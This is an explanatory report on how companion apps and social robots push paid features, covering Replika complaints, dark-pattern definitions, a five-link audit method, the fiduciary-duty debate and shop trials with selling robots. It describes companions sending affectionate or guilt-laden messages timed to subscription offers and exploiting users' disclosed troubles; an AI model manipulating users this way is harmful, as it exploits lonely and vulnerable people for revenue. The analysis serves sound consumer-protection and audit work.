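# Revenue-linked persuasion in social robots and companion apps, and how to audit it

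## How companion systems earn money and what an auditor has to show

A companion system is an app, toy or robot designed to hold an ongoing social relationship with its user. Unlike a general assistant, which answers a question and is done, a companion keeps the same character and relationship from one conversation to the next (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). The operator, the business that runs the system, writes the character's instructions and collects the revenue, so it may have a reason to use the character for selling. Revenue-linked persuasion is any attempt by a companion system to influence its user towards something that earns the operator money.

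*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines 800 Google Play reviews of Replika, a companion app that the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017. In 93 of these reviews, users complained of a romantic or sexual approach followed by a subscription offer. One user reported that, six messages in, the app offered blurred pictures of the character in lingerie because the character had "missed" them. Other users said that a prompt to buy the premium plan tended to follow such pictures. The 93 complaints don't show how common the practice was among ordinary users, because the researchers selected the 800 reviews for complaining of sexual harassment, and such complaints never reached 3 per cent of any month's reviews. The reviews date from 2017 to 2023, and the researchers reworded them to protect the writers' privacy.

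In January 2025, three advocacy groups made a similar allegation about Replika to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They claimed that clicking on a blurred "romantic" image opened an offer of the premium version, and that the app sent messages about upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged points in the conversation (Chow, 2025, *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*). Replika did not answer requests for comment.

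### The products and their prices

Companion apps offer text chat with a character whose looks and personality the user can often adjust, and usually voice calls and generated pictures. In early December 2026, Replika's paid plans cost $79.99 a year (Plus) and $89.99 a year (Max) in the United States, according to the price listing *Replika AI Companion*. The free version included about 100 messages, a short voice call and a few generated pictures of the character, called "selfies". Plus removed the chat limit and added full memory.

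Kindroid, an app whose users write their companion's personality, charged $13.99 a month in November 2026, or about $168 for a year paid monthly. It had dropped its free tier on 1 October, and new users got a single preview of about 50 messages. These figures come from AI Girlfriend App Guide's *Kindroid Review* (2026). The publisher earns referral fees from at least one rival app, so its verdicts deserve some suspicion, but the reviewer paid for a month and recorded what the checkout and billing pages showed.

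AI toys put a chatbot inside a doll or plush animal, and home robots add movement and sensors. The buyer pays for the hardware first, and the maker may then charge for the online service that runs the character. Sony began selling its robot dog Aibo in the United States in 2018 for about $2,900, including three years of cloud service. In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of a children's robot called Moxie, told owners that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers.

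Companion apps took $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). But operators have to pay for the computing behind every reply. Character.ai, where people chat with AI versions of their favourite characters, spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue was a little over $5.3 million. In October the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered bankruptcy and would look for a buyer under court supervision. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) pointed to lawsuits from families who claimed that their teenage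 children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported from the court papers that the company had already made its product worse for users and was still running down its cash.

### What each kind of income rewards

An operator that sells subscriptions is paid when a user signs up and again each time the user doesn't cancel, so it has an incentive to influence conversations shortly before those moments. Between payments, it may not want users online for as long as possible, because once someone has bought a year of unlimited chat, each further message adds to the operator's costs. The most profitable subscriber is attached enough to renew but doesn't talk very much.

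Message limits turn the free version into a limited trial. The operator gains if the allowance runs out when the user least wants to stop, which is more likely if the character has recently become affectionate or left something interesting unsaid. Heavy use can also lead to an upsell, an offer to move the user to a more expensive product, tier or add-on. The reviewer saw on Kindroid's billing page that Ultra, an add-on to the standard plan, would unlock after a bit more use.

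Many apps also sell their own currency. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded scripted sessions in five popular companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) in November 2025 and found in-app currency in all of them. Virtual money makes it harder to keep track of real spending, and a few leftover coins give the user a reason to come back. Selling currency also rewards frequent small requests, since each picture or clip is a separate sale. For example, an eight-second video of the Kindroid character used five of the reviewer's 24 credits. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency for their first visit of the day. Linky put this reward on its subscription screen, so anyone who collected it daily was likely to see the subscription options each time.

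Affection matters most when users buy clothes, furniture and gifts for the character. Rauh and colleagues observed that Replika's avatar stands in the background of the subscription screens and reacts warmly when the user buys something for it. Researchers use "anthropomorphic design" to mean features that make a machine seem to have feelings, needs, memories or a life of its own. Such features earn money fairly directly through gifts, because a user has little reason to buy a coat for a character that does not seem to want one.

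Advertising can reward different behaviour depending on where the advertisements appear. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat, which makes ten short visits worth more to the operator than one long one. An operator that matches advertisements to the content of conversations also has a reason to want users to disclose more. OpenAI matches advertisements this way in ChatGPT, a general assistant, and told users at the launch in February 2026 that they could avoid advertisements by paying or by accepting fewer free messages. By the end of August, annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), which gives these figures, models a monopoly platform that sets quality, advertising and prices together. In the model, advertisements make the middle plans worse, which gives premium subscribers less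 reason to downgrade, so the platform can charge them more for the same service. If the same holds for companion systems, which is conjecture, an operator would have a reason to keep the companion slightly disappointing on cheaper plans.

A robot's service plan brings in money whether or not the robot ever asks for anything. The operator profits when owners keep paying because they don't want the robot to stop working, and the money they have already spent on the hardware makes it harder to cancel. The operator might therefore gain more from a robot that seems to depend on its household than from one that talks about products.

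### Why people respond socially to machines

These incentives matter much more because people respond to companions as they would to other people. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate it. People who answered the questions on that same computer rated it more highly than people who answered identical questions on a different computer or on paper. Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that such behaviour is mindless, meaning that cues like language, turn-taking and a social role trigger habits people learned with other people before they stop to consider what the machine is. When asked directly, people denied that they would be polite to a computer. An auditor should therefore put little weight on a user's assurance that they know the companion is only software.

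The effect has limits. In a later experiment, all participants chatted by text with a computer that gave scripted replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person in the next room was typing. Those participants did much more to build a relationship than those who knew they were chatting with a program. A companion that has a voice and remembers last week's argument differs greatly from the computers in both experiments, and neither experiment involved buying anything.

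### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Where the concern is individual welfare, *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) defines a dark pattern as any interface that alters the user's choices to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare. Rauh and colleagues extend this to interfaces that manipulate information, and say that the designer's intent doesn't matter. Eight of the 19 definitions that Mathur and colleagues compared do require intent. Leaving it out suits an outside audit, one done without the operator's help, because the tester can see the screen but not the designer's motive. However, a definition without intent also counts designs that are clumsy rather than cynical.

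The definition works best on buttons and menus, where a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross for declining is plainly lopsided. Conversation requires finer distinctions, which Mathur and colleagues take from philosophy. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's conscious judgement, coercion uses force or threats, and manipulation subverts the person's decision-making so that the choice is no longer really theirs. Informing only supplies facts and leaves the user to weigh them.

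Suppose a user is about to run out of free messages. A notice that ten remain and that the yearly plan costs $79.99 is information. If the companion adds that the yearly plan suits somebody who chats most evenings, it is persuading, which is fine if the claim is true. A message that the character will be lonely tonight unless the user upgrades is manipulative, because that loneliness exists only to make the sale. Both the recommendation and the lonely message are pushes, meaning replies that steer the user towards the option the operator wants. An exploitative push uses a weakness the user has disclosed, such as distress or lack of money, as a reason or as pressure. For example, the companion might bring up a recent divorce the user had mentioned as a reason to pay.

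Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser and colleagues think so, while Wood and Noggle hold that it can happen in the open. The disagreement matters in practice for companions because a user may recognize a sad message as a sales device and pay anyway. Mild cases are also hard to classify. Trained annotators working with Rauh and colleagues could not agree on whether a character's message of thanks after a purchase was a dark pattern. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023), an article on European consumer law, tries to define the boundary with six categories of violated autonomy instead of a single test. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that online sellers can learn about individual customers and tailor the manipulation to each of them. His concern applies even more strongly to companions, because users tell them more about their troubles than customers tell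 most shops.

### The five links an audit must prove

To show that a revenue interest changes what a companion says, and that users lose by it, an auditor has to establish five things:

1. The operator earns from X, where X may be a subscription, a picture, an outfit or another visit.
2. The companion system pushes X.
3. The push would be weaker if X did not pay.
4. The user acts on the push.
5. The user is worse off as a result.

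An auditor who is 80 per cent sure of each of the five links, given the ones before it, should be only about 33 per cent sure of the whole chain, because the probabilities multiply. Some legal tests don't require all five links, but the broad accusation against companion systems depends on all of them.

Evidence about earnings is the easiest to get, and much of it is on the price page. The FTC can require companies to disclose more. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to describe their subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, along with the features they use to make sessions longer or more frequent, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). But an operator can rely on subscriptions for its income and mention them only in a settings menu. Character.ai's losses are evidence of a strong commercial motive, but they don't show that it influenced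 anything a character wrote.

The Replika reviews contain pushes, but they don't show whether a push comes from the operator's goal or from the language model's own habits. Models learn from human writing, in which people often say they miss each other, so "missed you" after six messages may be a poor imitation of romance that nobody at Luka asked for. The premium offer is easier to attribute to the operator, because somebody had to build that screen. Attribution is fairly easy for the fixed parts of an app and hard for generated text, and users often see both at once. In 20 of 171 instances of anthropomorphic design, Rauh and colleagues could not tell how far the interface or the model was responsible. The natural remedy is a paired test, with two runs that differ only in whether X earns the operator money.

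A push that demonstrably comes from the revenue goal may still fail to persuade. The reviewer who got the lingerie offer at the seventh message seems mostly to have found it funny. Walk-throughs like those by Rauh and colleagues show how an app works but, as they point out, do not directly test how users respond to it. Sales records alone cannot show whether a push worked either, because a user who upgrades after a tearful message might have upgraded that evening anyway. The auditor needs a comparison group, ideally a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who never receive the feature being tested.

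A purchase is not necessarily harmful, either. Somebody who pays $79.99 and gets a year of conversation they value has lost nothing obvious, even if a manipulative message prompted the payment. The ways a design can reduce a user's welfare include financial loss and invasion of privacy, according to Mathur and colleagues. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the groups behind the FTC complaint, adds damage to mental health and to social life. Some of that damage can occur without a sale, as when a user refuses to pay and feels guilty for the rest of the evening, so an auditor who looks only at purchases will miss it.

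## Ordinary selling or breach of trust: the opposing views

People can agree on everything a companion said to a user and still disagree about whether the operator did anything wrong. Suppose a user has talked to the same character every evening for three months, and one night the character mentions that the yearly plan would let them talk for longer. Some would say the business has offered a customer more of something the customer plainly likes, while others would say it has used a character the user confides in to make a sale. A proposed compromise would let operators sell this way if they declare their commercial goals and let outsiders test what their companions say.

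### The case for ordinary selling

People have always bought things from people they like. Hairdressers recommend shampoo, and the host of a Tupperware party earns something when friends place orders. Customers know this, and regulators don't ask whether the warmth is sincere. Even the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who worries that people trust robots too readily, accepts part of the comparison between robots and human sellers. *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (Hartzog, 2015) likens many misleading robots to a salesperson who reads the customer and adapts the pitch, a practice American law mostly tolerates.

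This view rests on consumer sovereignty, the idea that buyers rather than officials decide what is worth buying. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the FTC, defended it in a May 2026 speech to advertisers, *Prepared Remarks for “Advertising Day on the Hill”* (Mufarrige, 2026). He said that the agency doesn't try to second-guess people's preferences and that it objects to a business's conduct only when that conduct undermines their choice. He cited a 1984 decision in which the FTC said that it does "not look for evidence that the product selected is actually inferior" to the alternatives.

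Mufarrige was giving personal views on prices and event tickets, but the principle extends easily to companions. Many people pay for a streaming service they don't watch much, and no official asks whether it is good for them. An official who asked that about Replika would need a reason to think that lonely adults are worse than other people at judging their own lives.

There is also decent evidence that users benefit from what they pay for. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) paid people recruited online to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another participant, on YouTube, or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who knowingly talked to the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a person. YouTube made no clear difference, and people who did nothing felt lonelier. Participants also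 underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so some people who would benefit from a companion may never try one.

In a longer experiment, people talked to a more advanced version for 15 minutes a day. The published paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports that throughout the week they felt momentary relief after using it.

The researchers excluded about half of the recruits in the first experiment for failing a comprehension question, but the results held with those recruits included. They declared no competing interests, but the idea for the research came from an interview with Replika's chief executive and investors. Two of the four researchers co-founded Marsdata Academic, in Ankara, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

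A bigger limitation is that Jessie, a chatbot the researchers built themselves and offered for free, had nothing to sell. The experiments support the claim that companionship can be worth paying for, but they don't show whether it keeps its value when the companion also has a sales target.

Companion services also need revenue to pay for computing, and users suffer when a service closes. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) describes media reports from China in 2023 about women in distress after a popular "boyfriend app" shut down. If persuasive selling keeps such a service running, its users have a stake in that selling. Those who never pay may lose the most if the service closes, since subscribers fund their free messages.

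People who hold this view want regulators to punish lies, but not to supervise what a chatbot says. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI developers would probably be guilty of false advertising if they steered a model's answers towards objectives that users don't expect. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the FTC has not identified a single deceived consumer, and argues that shaping a model's answers is a form of editing, which the US Constitution protects as free speech. Fentonmiller approves, however, of the FTC's action against DoNotPay, which promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional.

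Much of this may not apply to companions. Fentonmiller's examples are news outlets and a Catholic chatbot, but an offer to sell something is commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly, and not at all when it misleads. A companion's sales pitch looks more like an advertisement than an editorial. Its ordinary affectionate talk is harder to classify, and an operator could argue that regulators may police the offer but not the weeks of such talk before it.

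Some advocates of AI selling would take the job away from the adviser altogether. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, argues that a general assistant should help buyers decide, and that a merchant who wants to close sales should run a separate agent that openly announces its commercial role. This agent would treat the buyer's needs as fixed requirements and would sometimes conclude that the buyer should purchase nothing. Tannenbaum proposes that it choose its behaviour, π, to maximise

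E[qualified progress(π)] − λ E[action misrepresentation(π)]

subject to a minimum level of product fit, a minimum level of support for its claims and a maximum level of consumer harm. Qualified progress means moving a suitable buyer towards a purchase, and λ sets the penalty for offering to do things the agent can't do. Fit and harm are limits rather than penalties, so the agent can't make up for an unsuitable sale by selling more.

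Aiso, the company behind the paper, has commercial ties to a sales agent called Javo, so it stands to gain if merchants adopt the idea. In Tannenbaum's own test of five invented shopping cases, instructing a model to sell raised the number of replies that proposed a concrete next step from two to five, but the number with a clearly correct recommendation stayed at three. In one case, the model recommended a 24-month contract to a buyer who might outgrow the office after six months. Five cases are too few to establish a general effect, and the result suits Aiso because it implies that merchants need a purpose-built agent rather than a sales prompt.

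### The case for a duty of loyalty

Unlike a hairdresser, a social robot or companion app can remember every confidence word for word and answer at three in the morning. Hartzog argues that people are vulnerable to robots mainly because they trust them, and that designers can build in the features that invite that trust. Boxie, a small robot made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got strangers to tell it stories largely because it was cute and unthreatening. The creator of its cardboard successor, BlabDroid, explained that people open up more to a robot that seems as vulnerable as they are. Both robots told people they were being filmed. Hartzog imagines a machine like Boxie working as a shopping assistant, able to record and analyse everything the customer does.

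Figueroa argues that the wrong lies in mixing two kinds of conversation. People talking to a companion reasonably believe they are in a relationship rather than a sales conversation, and a promotion in the same affectionate voice exploits that belief. Figueroa would therefore ban undisclosed promotion in such exchanges, and extends the concern to users who already pay for the app. Figueroa concedes that any single promotion is likely to look trivial, but argues that the practice could corrupt the medium when repeated across millions of conversations.

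Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, turns this kind of unease into an argument about what companies owe their users. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who holds power over another person's interests and has to use it for that person's benefit. Lange writes about AI assistants generally and counts companions among the clearest cases. Put in terms of companions, the argument goes like this:

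1. The operator has continuing control over things that matter to the user's welfare, such as the character's personality and memory and the methods it uses to hold attention.
2. The user is vulnerable to that control, because they can't see how the operator trains or monitors the system and so can't check whose interests it serves.
3. The user comes to rely on the operator's judgement, and each disclosure and month of shared history deepens that reliance.
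4. The operator has undertaken to act in the user's interest. It may never have promised this in writing, but it built a character that expresses concern and constancy, and it did so to invite reliance.
5. A business in this position owes the user four duties: loyalty, care (finding out what the product does to people), good faith (changing it only for purposes that fit the relationship) and candour (disclosing what users need to know to protect themselves).
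6. If the operator lets its interest in retention or spending shape the companion, it has a conflict of interest. That breaches loyalty whether or not anyone comes to harm.

The argument for a fiduciary duty depends mostly on the company's undertaking to the user, because control alone doesn't create a fiduciary. Lange points out that employers have a great deal of control over their employees' lives without being their trustees. Replika's marketing supports the argument, since De Freitas and colleagues quote an App Store listing that said the companion would make users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you". A sceptic can reply that a doll which says "I love you" commits its manufacturer to nothing. Lange answers that fiduciary duties depend on how a relationship actually developed, so a court can find an undertaking even where the contract denies one. That is a reasonable account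 of the doctrine, but it is far from obvious that a court would treat a chatbot's affection as a commitment by the company.

Trust law helps explain the claim about harm. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits commits a breach even if the venture does well. The law protects beneficiaries from the conflict of interest itself, because nobody can rely on judgement exercised under it.

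The loyalty standard reduces what an auditor has to prove. The full chain has five links and ends with a purchase and a loss of welfare. Under the loyalty standard, an auditor could stop after showing what the operator earns from and that those earnings influenced how it built the companion. An auditor who was 80 per cent sure of the first finding, and 80 per cent sure of the second if the first was true, would be 64 per cent sure of a breach. With the same confidence in each of the five links, the auditor would be 33 per cent sure of the whole chain. But the second finding concerns decisions inside the company, which an outside audit can't observe.

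For Lange, whether an operator has a conflict of interest depends on which measurements it uses to shape the system, not on whether it charges. An operator that optimises for signs of real benefit to users has no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. The conflict arises when the operator optimises for measures tied to retention or revenue. On this reading, an operator may charge a flat fee of $79.99 a year, much as a trustee may charge for her time, but it would breach its trust if it used renewal figures to decide how sad the character sounds.

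Lange takes the remedies from fiduciary practice. An operator that can eliminate a conflict must do so, for example by no longer using sales data to train the character. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, meaning that it has to keep the commercial interest away from decisions that affect users. Lange suggests four measures for this:

- separate teams for engagement targets and for the design of the system
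- independent review of training and evaluation
- records of why the company made each decision that affects users
- named people who answer for those decisions

If neutralising fails as well, the conflicted activity has to stop. Lange thinks this could happen. A financial adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice, whereas developers of commercial AI often train the system to increase the engagement measure itself.

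American law already has something similar for financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can act against "abusive" conduct, which includes taking unreasonable advantage of consumers who reasonably rely on a company to act in their interests. Hartzog suggests a similar power might suit cases where companies exploit people's bonds with robots. But his article as a whole recommends that the FTC take a light but steady approach and defer to industry standards, so it only partly supports the loyalty camp.

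Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, go further than Lange. They adapt Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism" to describe attachments that promise intimacy while ruling out a reciprocal relationship that respects the user's autonomy. If they are right, separating the sales team from the design team won't help much, because the product itself is a promise that nobody can keep. Their paper is theoretical, and it doesn't easily account for a user who knows the companion can't reciprocate and enjoys it anyway.

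### Declared goals and outside tests

The declared-goals proposal would let an operator sell through a companion if the operator stated in advance what it earns money from and what it has told or trained the companion to promote, and let independent testers check the statement. Parts of this idea already appear elsewhere. According to Techdirt, the FTC's July draft lets developers avoid liability if they disclose "clearly and conspicuously" that they prioritise something other than accuracy. Tannenbaum's sales agent would announce its role, and Lange's independent reviewers would have records to read.

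A declaration is appealing because it turns an argument about motives into a claim that somebody can check. Suppose an operator declares that its character may mention the yearly plan when the free messages are nearly gone, but never in reply to a user in distress. Testers can write a few hundred conversations with distressed users and count how often the plan comes up. If it comes up regularly, the operator has misinformed its customers, which defenders of consumer sovereignty already want to punish. This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the affection is real or where persuasion turns into manipulation. Honest operators would also benefit, since they currently have no good way to prove their honesty.

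The weak point is the assumption that people can protect themselves from a sales motive if they know about it. Lange argues that a warning at sign-up that a system tends to flatter its users would fail when it was needed, because people forget such warnings or assume that the current conversation is an exception. A notice that "this companion may promote paid features" would probably fail for the same reasons. People in the 1990s experiments were polite to a computer even though they knew it was one.

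A notice attached to each sales message might work better. Tannenbaum cites Farmer and Harding (2026), who found that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products an AI recommends, relative to those a human recommends. But if notices reduce sales, operators have an incentive to make them easy to miss.

An operator could also make a declaration that is true but leaves out what matters. Suppose it tries a thousand opening lines, keeps the ones that precede renewals, and ends up with a needy character that no employee asked for. It could truthfully say that it never instructed the companion to sell. A useful declaration would therefore have to cover the measurements used to select and train the character as well as the written instructions. Testing also has limits, because testers may miss subtle pushes and an operator that knows the test can prepare the companion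 for it.

Some sales tactics would be unacceptable even if the operator disclosed them, such as having a companion bring up a user's divorce when offering an upgrade. The proposal therefore needs a minimum standard that disclosure cannot waive, but writing one reopens the argument about manipulation that the proposal was meant to avoid.

Figueroa's firm line between commercial and personal conversation suggests a stricter version, in which the companion never sells and instead hands the user over to a separate sales agent. This would protect the user much less if the sales agent could read what the user had told the companion, such as details of a divorce.

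### How each side answers the others

Supporters of a loyalty duty deny that buying and renewing show what people value. Their best evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), in which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They set the warmth by altering the model's internal activity, so participants couldn't easily change it by asking the model to behave differently. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

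In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But participants' sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with warmer versions. People who had talked to warm versions also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in the future. Warmth made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health. Overall, 23 per cent of participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less, and an operator that judged satisfaction only by renewals would count them among its most satisfied customers.

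Defenders of ordinary selling can fairly reply that the largest group, 45 per cent, came to like and want the conversations more, and that warmth caused no measurable damage to mental health. No one in the study was buying a subscription. People also keep wanting many things they no longer enjoy, and regulators rarely intervene for that reason alone.

Longer studies don't settle the matter. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question, but their scores on a broader measure of social connection did not decline significantly. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social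 ties who seek emotional support from companions, though some may have turned to a companion because they were already unhappy. The evidence for same-day relief is much better than the evidence for any benefit that lasts as long as a yearly plan.

The loyalty side can also draw on some of Mufarrige's speech. Mufarrige accepts that sellers of sophisticated products may sometimes leave the technical workings obscure. Car buyers don't need to understand the engine, but they need to know the price. Defenders of ordinary selling would compare a companion's sales goal to the engine, since the user can see the offer and what it costs. For the loyalty side, a hidden motive matters as much as a hidden fee, because it affects how much weight a sensible person would give the advice.

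Mufarrige also praises the FTC's settlement with the drug-benefit manager Express Scripts, in which the agency acted on incentives directly. The company must disclose payments to consultants who also work for employers, partly to make it harder for those consultants to steer employers towards more expensive plans. Supporting free choice is evidently compatible with some conflict-of-interest rules, at least for professional advisers.

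Those who see the practice as ordinary selling can object that if a breach requires no harm, a company can be blamed even when all its customers are content. They can add that Lange's last remedy might close services people depend on, because engagement is so hard to separate from training. Some legal scholars, including Easterbrook and Fischel, regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, the ones the parties would have chosen if they had bargained. If so, an operator might be able to remove the duty with a clear enough clause, and the dispute would return to what users had agreed to. Lange leaves that question open.

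Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticised fiduciary duties for digital platforms from the opposite direction, warning that calling platforms fiduciaries could crowd out tougher rules. In response, Lange limits the duties to long relationships in which users come to rely on the system, and proposes them as an addition to regulation.

Neither camp thinks declaring a system's goals is enough. Fentonmiller doubts that disclosure would work as a legal defence. Truthly, the Catholic chatbot, discloses its religious outlook but also advertises that it tells the truth, and the FTC might decide that the advertising negates the disclosure. A companion that discloses a sales goal but claims to care only about the user would have the same problem. The loyalty side thinks disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest and gives the operator something to cite when users complain.

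### The questions that divide them

Part of this disagreement is about values, and no experiment will show whether a company ought to profit from affection. Much of the rest depends on four questions of fact:

1. Does a social agent sell more than a plain one? If people buy no more from a companion than from a menu, the duty of loyalty may survive as a principle, but there is little urgency about enforcing it. If they buy much more, the comparison with the hairdresser starts to look too comfortable.
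2. Does the operator's revenue shape what the companion says? Clinginess might come from the human writing that models learn from. In that case rules about commercial goals would miss the cause, and free companions would behave just as badly.
3. Can outsiders detect a revenue goal? The declared-goals proposal collapses if they can't, because a false declaration would carry little risk. Regulators would then have to inspect companies from the inside or take their word for it.
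4. Can regulators reach the conduct with the laws they have? If existing rules on deception and unfairness already cover exploitative pushes, a new duty of loyalty adds little. If those rules stop at false prices and hidden fees, an operator could manipulate a lonely user with a perfectly accurate price list.

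## Do people buy more when a robot or friendly agent asks?

Sometimes they do, but the evidence from real sales is thin. In one bakery, a robot slightly raised the share of sales that went to the bread it recommended. In an anime shop, daily sales roughly doubled while a robot worked there, though the increase has several other possible explanations. Experiments that only ask people what they would buy have had mixed results on whether a warm, human-like seller does better than a plain one.

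Studies also differ in whether they compare a selling robot with no robot, a human clerk, or the same robot with a different manner. The operator of a companion would want a different comparison, between sales when the character makes an offer and sales when the same words appear on a menu.

### Real purchases in shops

*Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks* (Okafuji, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes the bakery trial, which took place in Osaka and Kyoto in April 2022. For 15 days in each of two shops, Sota, a humanoid robot about 30 centimetres tall, chatted with customers in a childlike voice and recommended five of the roughly 50 kinds of bread on sale. The clerks in one shop mostly left Sota to work alone, while those in the other backed up its recommendations. When Sota recommended the salt bread, for example, a clerk would say that the shop recommended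 it too.

The researchers compared the hours when the robot was on with the hours when it stood still. In the shop where clerks joined in, the five breads made up 7.1 per cent of items sold with the robot off (305 of 4,305) and 8.6 per cent with it on (400 of 4,637). That is about 70 extra items in 15 days, or fewer than five a day. The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the robot worked alone, the share fell from 15.5 to 14.5 per cent, which could easily be chance.

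Even the small gain is uncertain. The hours without the robot were mainly early morning and evening, when people may want different bread. Clerks joined in at only one shop, so something peculiar to that shop could explain the result. The researchers measured the five breads' share of sales rather than total sales, so customers may have swapped one bun for another without spending more. Sota also wasn't speaking on its own. Voice actors spoke through it remotely and were instructed not to admit to customers that they were human.

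The change over time may matter more for companions. In the shop with the helpful clerks, turning the robot on raised the recommended breads' share by 7.5 per cent in the first half of the trial and by 42.2 per cent in the second. In the other shop, it lowered the share by 20.3 per cent in the first half and raised it by 8.8 per cent in the second. Okafuji and colleagues suggest that customers came to like the robot as they got used to it, but they had no separate data on returning customers.

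The trial most like a companion app used Tachikoma, a talking robot from the *Ghost in the Shell* animated series. *An Animation Character Robot That Increases Sales* (Matsumura and Shiomi, 2022) describes a phone app in which the character chatted, set quizzes and adapted its manner to the user. Between chats, it offered to reserve merchandise. Users who accepted could collect their purchase from a shop, where a large Tachikoma robot greeted them by name, drew on their chat history and handed over the goods.

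A shop in Tokyo sold an average of 86,450 yen (about $760) of the series' merchandise a day during 14 days of the winter holidays, compared with 40,025 yen during 14 days of the summer holidays and 43,041 yen over the shop's first six months. The difference between the holiday periods was statistically large (r = 0.60), but the researchers did not randomly assign days with and without the robot. Matsumura and Shiomi acknowledge that new products and events also affect sales at such a shop. The robot itself attracted fans, and each reservation came with a 15-minute slot to meet it, so some people may have bought merchandise mainly for that meeting.

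On an average day during the trials, 834 people used the app, opening it about ten times each. Of the 2,504 users who reserved something, only 208 bought it, because there weren't enough slots for the rest. These figures don't show that the character persuaded anybody, because no comparison group got the same offer from an ordinary menu.

A better-controlled trial found no increase in purchases. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *From Metrics to Meaning*, put Sota at the entrance of a Japanese bedding shop, this time using a language model to generate its speech. Over 12 days they alternated between no robot, the robot, and the robot on a stand with a sample pillow. The share of passers-by who stopped rose from 0.73 per cent without the robot to 1.50 per cent with it and 2.48 per cent with the robot on the stand. Without the robot, 17 of 20,180 passers-by bought something, compared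 with 18 of 21,938 with the robot and 13 of 20,035 with the robot on the stand.

Those 48 purchases are too few to rule much out. By a rough calculation, the robot alone could have done anything from halving the purchase rate to almost doubling it, compared with no robot. The staff interviews are more informative. The robot mostly attracted children, and one clerk said that "children don't buy beds". Clerks, who usually made the sale, also held back from approaching customers who were talking to the robot. The lead researchers on both Sota trials work for CyberAgent, a Tokyo internet company with a large advertising business, which makes the disappointing result more credible.

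### What a physical body adds

A robot's physical presence attracts attention. When Malaika Brengman and colleagues compared a Pepper robot with a tablet kiosk outside a chocolate shop, more people interacted with the robot, more of them entered the shop, and revenue rose. Okafuji and colleagues cite a department-store trial in which an android sold about twice as much as the average human salesperson. They also cite laboratory work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who found that a robot's gaze and gestures persuaded people more than its voice alone did.

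A tablet kiosk isn't a character, so comparing one with a robot doesn't isolate the effect of the robot's body. To do that, researchers would have to give a robot and a phone the same personality and script. The Tachikoma trial used both a robot and a phone, but it joined them into one system, so its sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

Unlike a shop, a companion such as Replika already has its user's attention. If a physical body helps a companion to sell, it probably does so by some means other than attracting attention, for example by making it feel ruder to refuse.

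### What people say they would buy

Most of the other experiments involve imaginary money. Chan (2025), in *Robots vs Humans*, ran three online experiments on how hotels upsell better rooms and cross-sell extras such as spa packages, each with 205 American participants. Participants watched a video and imagined checking in to a hotel around their birthday. A human or robot agent noticed the date in their passport, gave them a pen and a free late check-out, and made an offer.

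When the agent only upsold, participants thought they got better value from the human than from the robot (5.90 against 5.56 out of 7) and were more willing to deal with the human again (5.98 against 5.70). Cross-selling alone gave similar results. When the agent did both, the robot scored higher, with a value rating of 5.82 against 5.35. Chan suggests that customers may appreciate a robot's efficiency and consistency when there is more to sell.

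In every experiment, between 92 and 97 per cent of participants said they would buy, which left hardly any room for one seller to outperform the other. These participants had just imagined receiving a gift, and real hotel guests are unlikely to be as willing to buy.

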